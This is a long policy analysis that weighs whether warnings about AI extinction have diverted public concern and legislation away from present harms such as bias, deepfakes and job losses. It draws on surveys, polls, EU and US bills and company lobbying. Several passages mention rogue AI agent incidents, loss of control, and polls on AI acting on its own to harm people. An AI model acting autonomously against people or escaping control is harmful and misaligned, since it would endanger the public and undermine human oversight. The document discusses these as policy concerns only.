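*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* describes a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, where the audience heard sustained arguments about existential risk from AI. The survey tracked opinions about that risk but not about present harms, so the results can't settle whether one distracts from the other.

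Ratings also don't make participants choose between concerns. Someone can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, even though time spent campaigning against one is time not spent on the other. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition among their other measures, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but people who sign up for such studies may follow the news differently from other people. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments.

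Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had accepted the distraction argument, praised the paper and said publicly that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not the reason. He also distinguished individuals' opinions, which the experiments measure, from the advocacy coalitions that influence policy.

### Searches and followers in 2023

The researcher who wrote the 2023 analysis of grants to AI ethics groups also looked for diversion in Google searches. He assumed that general interest in AI affects searches about extinction, present harms and the people who work on those harms. He controlled for that interest and estimated how searches on 14 topics changed when searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary.

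He could not distinguish the effect from zero for ten of the topics. Searches for Emily Bender, a linguist critical of the extinction warnings, rose by 0.4 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

He concluded that there was no diversion and named only copyright as a possible exception. He thought that exception uninformative because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate for AI ethics searches also leans towards diversion, though it is small. Searches for both terms were higher after the surge of interest in extinction than before it, so if the estimates are right, talk of extinction only slowed their rise.

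These estimates hold only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, which the author admitted was unrealistic. He also called his evidence weak. For instance, a newspaper story about an extinction warning might quote Bender as a critic, and readers might then look up both the warning and Bender. They would have learned her name, but not necessarily anything about harm to welfare recipients.

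His Twitter figures have the same weakness. Prominent critics of present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before, and Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each had a sudden jump. But all three were publicly arguing about extinction at the time, and some of the new followers may have followed them because of that.

Search data over a longer period suggest that the public never took much interest in extinction from AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letters and an international summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. On this evidence, a present harm did more than the extinction warnings to interest people in regulation.

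### Which warnings make people act?

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested which messages would persuade people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

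Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. It ranked slightly higher, at fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological explanations, which are that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The survey didn't test these explanations, and it measured which message people preferred, not whether they later acted. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to jobs with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public about AI, so they had a practical interest in finding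 a message that works.

The result doesn't show that talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms, although it is sometimes taken as support for the diversion claim. Imagine that an advertisement about extinction persuades two people in a hundred to write to a legislator, while one about jobs persuades six. A campaigner who chooses the extinction advertisement gets four fewer letters for every hundred viewers, even if none of those viewers cares any less about jobs.

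The survey couldn't show whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Respondents had to choose between messages, so one theme could score well only if others scored badly. A test of diversion needs a comparison group that has not seen the extinction message, as in the Zurich experiments. If anything, the extinction message's low score is evidence against diversion, because a message that people find uncompelling probably won't draw much attention away from other issues.

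### What the polls have recorded

Concern about AI in daily life rose most in the months when the risk of human extinction from AI first became major news. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT's success could explain the rise, but the timing fits poorly with the view that talk of extinction made people complacent about AI in daily life.

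Fear of extinction and other worries rose together in the first half of 2025, according to YouGov (2025). If fear of extinction were replacing the other worries, they should have fallen as it rose.

| Concern about AI | March 2025 | June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of the human race (very or somewhat concerned) | 37% | 43% |
| Misleading deepfakes (very concerned) | 58% | 63% |
| Dependence on technology (very concerned) | 45% | 50% |
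| Less human creativity and drive (very concerned) | 44% | 49% |
| Fewer face-to-face interactions (very concerned) | 41% | 46% |

The June poll had a margin of error of about four points, so none of these rises is conclusive on its own. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, however, fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Fear of extinction is unlikely to explain this fall, because the share who feared for their own jobs or hours stayed at about 35%. More recently, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

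Later polls were taken after warnings about rogue AI agents had made loss of control seem less hypothetical. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 53% also thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and were also concerned about jobs.

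In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. Someone worried about human misuse could be thinking of a fake video or an engineered plague, so the result doesn't show that people worry more about present harms than about catastrophe.

Fear of extinction has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. If this fear diverts attention from present harms, the effect should be strongest among liberals. To test this, a pollster would need to follow the same liberals over time and ask them about hiring software or surveillance as well as extinction.

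Support for ordinary rules remains high. In August 2026, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation. Fewer than 6% opposed any of several disclosure rules, including one requiring schools to disclose when AI evaluates students.

Polls like these are weaker evidence than an experiment, and they reveal little about people's priorities. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, before the September warnings. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

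People who can list only two issues have to leave others out, so limited attention could matter more here than on a rating scale. But most voters don't list AI, and if fear of extinction led them to, AI would usually displace an issue like the economy or health care. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

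## Have lawmakers traded rules on present harms for rules on catastrophe?

Polls don't show what legislatures have done, because legislatures often act on subjects that few voters put first. Legislators can hold only so many hearings and strike only so many bargains in a session. If they used some of these on AI catastrophe, rules on present harms should be fewer or weaker than they would otherwise have been.

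Nobody can observe how many laws on present harms lawmakers would have passed if they had ignored catastrophe. Suppose a state passed ten laws a year on deepfakes, chatbots and biased software before 2023, and has passed twelve a year since. If the spread of AI would have led it to pass fifteen, something has displaced three laws even though the count rose. If the count had instead fallen to eight, the cause might be a new governor or a campaign by employers.

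Displacement is slightly more plausible if rules on present harms weakened soon after catastrophe rose on the agenda, and if the people who weakened them gave catastrophe as a reason. A bill that trades protection against one danger for protection against another would be better evidence, because anyone can read its terms. Members of Congress wrote several bills in 2025 and 2026 that come close to making such a trade.

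### AlgorithmWatch's account of the EU AI Act

In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making in Europe, published *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, a short history of how concern about catastrophe displaced concern about present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that official documents before 2023 listed only proven risks of AI and never societal collapse. Technology executives then signed that year's open letters. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, by this account, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

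The claim about documents is roughly right. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt with uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and did not discuss extinction. But *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report of October 2016, described a scenario in which superintelligent machines wipe out humanity, and concluded that such worries should have little effect on current policy. In its 2021 AI strategy, the British government said it took the long-term risk from non-aligned general AI seriously. So some officials had heard the argument well before the open letters, and most had set it aside.

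Von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament on September 13, 2023. In the same speech, she asked the Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. She presented the companies' voluntary commitments as a stopgap until the Act applied.

The account is wrong about the months after the speech, when negotiators made the Act stricter on several present harms. The text they agreed in December 2023 banned most AI that reads the emotions of employees or pupils, and the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The Commission had proposed neither ban in 2021. Civil liberties groups reasonably complained about the exceptions for police. The main attempt to weaken the Act that autumn came from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted codes of conduct instead of binding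 rules on general-purpose models. They cited European competitiveness, and the rules they opposed were the ones most closely related to catastrophic risk.

The Commission did propose weakening the Act, but not until November 2025, 26 months after the speech. It wanted to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states accepted the later date in May 2026 and added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

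The outcome looks something like displacement. Duties on the largest general-purpose models, including a duty to assess systemic risks, took effect on schedule in August 2025, while job applicants have to wait until the end of 2027 for protection against biased screening tools. The Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards for high-risk systems. The heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had made simpler rules a priority the year before, and the Trump administration was threatening tariffs over European digital laws.

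These pressures are enough to explain the delay, and the people applying them seldom mentioned extinction. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by hand-wringing about safety. By then many governments had lost interest in AI safety, so Kayser-Bril would need to explain how earlier talk of catastrophe weakened a law two years later. He offers no document or witness, and leaves open whether the executives had a plan or simply noticed that talking about catastrophe worked.

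### One week in 2023

Critics have better evidence from Britain. On November 1 and 2, 2023, the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic themes: misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities, and loss of control over them. The fourth covered elections, bias, crime and inequality together.

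A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so a session on loss of control takes the place of one on another topic. More than 100 signatories, including trade unions and rights groups, called the summit a missed opportunity and said it excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI. In a speech in London that week, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

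But the Bletchley summit made no binding rules, so it did not trade rules on present harms for rules on catastrophe. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed mentioned bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm, but did not require them to act on any of these. The summit's most lasting product was Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and originally planned to study effects on society too. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the new remit explicitly excluded attention to bias. This is close to a documented case of displacement, but of research rather than rules. The cause may have been diplomatic, since the change came three days after Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

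Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered both present harms, such as discrimination, and catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons. Its drafters evidently did not have to drop one to include the other. The order told developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report their safety tests to the government. It also told federal agencies to act on bias in tenant screening, benefits and criminal justice, to develop ways of labelling AI-generated content that could deceive people, and to write principles for employers whose use of AI affected workers.

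President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended both the reporting duty for large models and the instructions on bias. In March, *Wired* reported that the government had dropped both the phrases "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from an agreement with outside researchers.

One part of Biden's programme, the American AI Safety Institute, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In both countries, then, work on security outlasted work on bias. Years of warnings about catastrophe may have helped officials justify keeping the security work. But the new administration regarded rules against algorithmic bias as left-wing ideology and would probably have scrapped them even without those warnings.

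### What American states have passed

Most binding AI rules in the United States are state laws, so a shift in focus from present harms to catastrophe should be visible in them. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. Public Citizen found at least 200 existing state laws on automation, ranging from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Testing for that shift would require yearly counts by subject with consistent definitions, but these figures are only totals.

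Even so, the number of laws passed puts a rough limit on the problem. By June 2026, legislatures in only three states, California, New York and Illinois, had passed broad laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. If each of those laws had displaced one on a present harm, the loss would be small compared with the 200 that exist. A difficult frontier bill may take far more of a legislature's time than a deepfake bill, so each could have displaced several laws, but even that would be hard to call a general retreat from regulating present harms.

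The same states also kept legislating on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed measures on chatbots and deepfake pornography as well as frontier safety, and a New York law on AI in advertising took effect in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Connecticut now makes employers say whether mass layoffs are related to AI.

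Some rules on present harms were blocked or delayed. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and fire people, calling its restrictions too broad. In August 2025, Colorado postponed its law against algorithmic discrimination after businesses complained about the cost of complying. Neither decision depended on an argument about superintelligence.

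Bills on catastrophe face some of the same opponents as bills on present harms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026 that died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If the White House wanted to use catastrophe as an excuse to drop other rules, it would have had little reason to oppose a Republican's bill on catastrophe.

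### The 99 to 1 vote

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, a power known as preemption. Because Congress has passed little AI law, preemption could remove many of the protections Americans have against AI. Legislators can also offer preemption in exchange for other rules.

The first big attempt to block state AI rules offered almost nothing in return. In the spring of 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. They later changed the ban so that states that kept regulating AI would lose subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Supporters said a patchwork of state rules was holding the industry back and weakening it against China. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate that he could hardly imagine complying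 with 50 sets of rules.

This moratorium would have blocked state laws on both catastrophe and present harms, without setting a federal standard for either. Its opponents included most Republican governors, AI safety advocates, and parents whose children had died after being harmed online. One of these parents, Megan Garcia, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

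Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main sponsor, tried to save it by cutting it to five years and exempting some laws. According to CFO Dive, the exemptions included laws on deceptive practices, children's safety online, and people's names, images, voices and likenesses. The moratorium could still block even these laws if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations, first accepted the compromise and then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the whole provision, and Cruz voted with the majority.

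Cruz offered to spare the laws whose beneficiaries had the loudest advocates, namely parents and country musicians. His list left out laws on catastrophe and on biased hiring software. Under the deal, job applicants would have lost protection while other victims of present harms kept theirs, and superintelligence would have played no part in that choice.

### Preemption in exchange for protecting children

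Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by that November Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Congress did not adopt it. In December President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single national framework and directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

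Blackburn then wrote her own preemption bill. Her March 2026 draft would put Trump's order into law as "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It would also give AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and require platforms and chatbot companies to protect children.

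According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, a law firm's analysis, the draft would spare generally applicable law and expressly let states go further in two of its titles. Elsewhere, federal rules would prevail over conflicting state rules, and the draft would replace many state rules on digital replicas of people. Blackburn promoted the draft as protection for children, creators, conservatives and communities. Preemption can therefore be paired with rules on present harms as easily as with rules on catastrophe, and its supporters seem willing to try whichever might get enough votes.

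### What the June 2026 House draft offered

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined new duties for frontier developers with three years of preemption, the bargain that critics of friendly AI would most expect.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. An independent organisation licensed by CAISI would have to audit each company within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*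 adds that developers would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone might be about to die. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). It would also address a present harm by requiring employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

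In return, states could not make or enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The table combines Trahan's explanation with FPF's reading of the text.

| Kind of state law | What the House draft would do |
| --- | --- |
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Replace them with federal duties, which state attorneys general could help to enforce |
| California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data | Override it |
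| California's rule that large AI companies watermark generated images, audio and video | Override part of it, and have a federal agency write voluntary standards |
| Rules on how companies deploy, sell or use AI | Keep them |
| General laws on civil rights, labour, privacy, copyright and product liability | Keep them |
| Rules that make a developer change a model's training or design before release | Unclear, and probably a matter for the courts |

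The state laws most exposed to preemption were those on catastrophe, so the draft bill mainly replaced one set of catastrophe rules with another. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" those laws, but Roll Call points out that the text doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner says the bill would not override the state measures it describes, including Illinois's. That is hard to reconcile with either Trahan's explanation or FPF's analysis.

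The definite losses on present harms were two California transparency rules, one of them only in part. New York City's law on hiring software would probably have survived, because it regulates employers who use the software. Less obviously, states would also have lost the power to require companies to test models before release (Insurance Journal, 2026). A state that wanted developers to check a general-purpose model for racial bias before selling it to employers would have had to wait three years or regulate the employers instead. Many state laws also put duties on both developers and users, and FPF expected disputes about whether these laws counted as regulating developers or users.

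Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said that the draft "trades away existing and future child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws". This claim is too strong about existing civil rights laws, which the draft kept, but fairer about future laws. Two union leaders called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. J. B. Branch of Public Citizen warned that the new duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

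The groups most worried about catastrophe did not accept the bargain either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's audits and its attention to loss of control, but said states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection than the draft would. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best federal attempt so far to govern frontier AI, but recommended that Congress not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

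If the diversion claim described these groups well, they would have accepted the deal, which offered nationwide audits for catastrophic risk and would mostly have hurt other people's causes. Self-interest explains part of their refusal, since the draft would also have stopped states from writing stricter frontier laws. But Steinhauser and Carson both also defended state laws on present harms.

The trade group NetChoice objected that the audits threatened trade secrets, and the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

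Obernolte and Trahan followed the June draft with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It kept the audits, risk plans and incident reports, and would set a single national standard for reporting and auditing catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed its "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Obernolte's summary doesn't mention layoffs. The June draft's provisions on catastrophe thus moved ahead of those on jobs. This slightly supports the critics, although the narrower preemption also left states more room to act on jobs themselves.

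### The September 2026 Senate draft

Cruz meanwhile began working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. The summer's incidents with AI agents had alarmed Congress, as had a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people close to the talks considered this the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. Cruz said it was about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats".

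The senators published no text of the bill, so accounts of its terms come from people who had seen or discussed it. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

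That would be a much stronger power than anything in the House bills, which relied on disclosure and audits. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and the diversion claim depends mainly on how many. People facing present harms would lose nothing if it overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk. If it overrode state AI laws in general, they would lose the protection of perhaps 200 statutes, and the duty of care offered in return would not cover them.

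The senators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns about the bill. Others wanted to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, while Representative Ro Khanna proposed certifying new models and making companies criminally liable.

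Committee time is limited, as the diversion claim assumes, but on at least one occasion it went to a present harm instead of catastrophe. Cruz, the committee's chairman, had scheduled a session on AI safety for before the August recess, but cancelled it to concentrate on legislation to protect children.

### The letter of September 16

Twenty organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders during these talks. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), said that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, safety standards set by the government rather than companies, and compulsory independent audits of advanced models.

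The signatories came from both sides of the old argument. The two groups behind the open letters of 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety (through its political arm), signed. So did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, the institute that Hibbard had criticised in 2003, signed as an individual. All of them endorsed both the statement that AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and the request that Congress respect the states' right to regulate.

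The groups' refusal is better evidence than a joint statement of goodwill would be, because they were refusing something specific. The Senate draft would have created a power to block dangerous models, which those worried about catastrophe had wanted for years, but they declined to support it at the expense of stronger state laws. The refusal risked little in one respect, since the draft had no published text and might never have passed. They might behave differently if a real bill were one vote short.

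A sceptic can also point to the order of the letter's demands. The minimum conditions all concern advanced AI in general or catastrophic risk in particular. Safety rules for children's chatbots appear near the end, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". The coalition was broad, but it did not include the people who had argued most strongly that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination. The Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute did not sign, and neither did any trade union.

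### Control over models without a law

The Senate talks had stopped by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the November election. The only AI measure that Congress could plausibly have passed by then was a fairly weak one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). None of the preemption proposals had become law by early December 2026.

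Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that many members of the newly elected Congress want stricter rules, but that their bills will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. The veto threatens strict rules on both catastrophe and present harms. It may also make lawmakers more tempted to trade rules on present harms for rules on catastrophe, because a bill that overrides state laws is one of the few kinds of AI bill this White House has asked for.

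The executive branch had meanwhile taken some control over frontier models on its own. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for developers to share new models with the government before release, so officials can check them for threats to national security and cybersecurity. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until July 1. OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published by *Lawfare* in October, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

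Fear of catastrophe has therefore led to real constraints on AI companies, and the government did not have to give up any rule on bias or fraud to impose them. But officials impose these constraints at their own discretion. In November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. A company that loses a model for three weeks cannot easily tell which standard it failed, and voters cannot tell whether officials are applying the same standard to its competitors.

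That matters for a complaint about powerful institutions, because the federal government is one of them. The Senate draft would at least have let a company challenge a blocked release in court under a published statute. LawAI made a similar point about the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which it called the "Fable incident" after one of the models. It thought the incident showed that Congress needed to address the national security risks of advanced AI, and to do so openly and on a sound legal basis.

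## Do AI companies use talk of future danger to escape regulation?

Several critics argued in 2026 that AI executives warn of catastrophe to avoid rules. The critics relied mostly on executives' statements in essays, interviews and open letters. Companies' positions on bills are better evidence, especially when the bills address catastrophic risk, because a company then has to decide whether to support the kind of law its own warnings seem to call for.

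### The accusation

Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives have reversed this method by playing up a danger that nobody has yet observed, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and the companies look like the only ones able to control the technology. He notes that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 then paused.

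Kayser-Bril also cites a precedent, Elon Musk's 2013 promotion of the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory. He says this was a successful attempt to derail a planned high-speed railway in California, but construction of the railway began in 2015.

Mulgan, a former head of policy for the British prime minister Tony Blair, starts from a contradiction. To raise money, AI companies have to call their technology transformative, but if it is, private companies are hardly the right people to guide it. He lists seven moves that they use to get around this:

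1. **Distract:** promote ethics centres and model safety instead of legislation.
2. **Amplify:** issue vague statements about the end of humanity.
3. **Mystify:** describe AI as something magical.
4. **Feint:** call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private.
5. **Co-opt:** get allies into key positions in capital cities.
6. **Threaten:** warn governments that investment will go elsewhere.
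7. **Block:** prevent the creation of public institutions strong enough to challenge the companies.

Only the second move depends on talk of catastrophe. Companies in other industries, such as oil, could use most of the others. Mulgan's main example of an empty statement is an open letter on safe and beneficial AI that followed a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. He says nobody acted on it, but Musk gave $10 million for safety research that year, and the Future of Life Institute distributed much of it to 37 teams. The money funded research but didn't lead to any law, and the lack of a law is closer to Mulgan's real complaint.

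Matt Stoller (2026), who writes a newsletter about monopoly, accuses executives in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* of engineering a "slow-motion panic" just as Anthropic prepared to sell shares at a valuation of several trillion dollars. He doubts that the companies have a sustainable business, since they compete fiercely with one another and with cheaper Chinese models. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the warnings a "misdirection play" that hides the companies' reluctance to regulate themselves and delays government oversight. He thinks executives demand national and global rules because such rules are hard to get, and he advises any chief executive who wants AI to slow down to start with their own company.

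Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks that staff at the AI companies really do believe they may be building something that could end humanity. But he considers them ideologues who share the same extreme beliefs, and he expects their employers to abandon any promise that becomes inconvenient. He also thinks the Trump administration could not regulate AI sensibly, and he would rather slow the industry by opposing data centres.

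### Are the warnings sincere?

The best evidence that the warnings are sincere is that several executives gave them before they had anything to sell. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reproduces part of a 2013 debate on strategy between Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic but did not then work in technology. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and that governments should regulate its development.

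People with no stake in the companies are worried too. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. He also lists people who gave up money to warn about the danger, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

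This is strong evidence against the theory that companies invented the danger, but much weaker evidence about how they use talk of it. Amodei could have sincerely feared superintelligence in 2013 and still, as the head of a very valuable company, find it easy to believe that the safest course is for that company to stay ahead. Karpf's position allows for this possibility, which people overlook when they argue about whether executives are lying.

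### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an AI executive privately thinks catastrophic risk is fictional and talks about it only to keep legislators away from bias and copyright. That executive should welcome a bill on catastrophic risk, because it would distract legislators from those issues. A light version would cost the company almost nothing. Audits would make a strict version more expensive, and a regulator might delay a product without good reason, but the executive should still prefer it to a strict law on present harms.

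An executive can sincerely fear catastrophe and still be biased toward his company's interests. Such an executive will support a law that makes every rival do what his company already does, but ask for changes to a law that would let an outsider stop its next model.

A third possibility is that a company may offer safety work as a substitute for law, either by citing its own tests and policies as a reason not to regulate it or by asking that voluntary steps count as legal compliance. For comparison, the table also includes a fourth kind of company, one that is sincere about safety and willing to make sacrifices for it.

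| Explanation | Response to a light law on catastrophe | Response to a strict law on catastrophe | Costly voluntary steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insincere talk | Welcomes it as a decoy | Fights it less than strict laws on present harms | Avoids them |
| Sincere talk that suits the company | Supports it | Asks for a weaker version | Takes some, if rivals gain little |
| Safety work in place of law | Asks for voluntary steps to count as compliance | Opposes it and cites its own safeguards | Takes them and uses them to argue against law |
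| Sincere and willing to pay | Supports it | Supports it | Takes them even if rivals gain |

One company can fit several rows, since its lobbyists, researchers and chief executive may want different things.

### Three state bills

Three American bills on frontier models put companies to this test between 2024 and 2025.

| Bill | Main duties | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047 | For models that cost more than $100 million to train: a safety plan, the ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audits, and exposure to lawsuits by the state over mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
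| California's SB 53 | For the largest developers: publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As passed in June 2025: safety plans, incident reports, and a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought it close to SB 53 |

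SB 1047 was stricter than SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, which rely mainly on disclosure. All three were aimed at the biggest developers, not small ones, which counts against the theory that large companies talk about danger to burden smaller rivals with rules.

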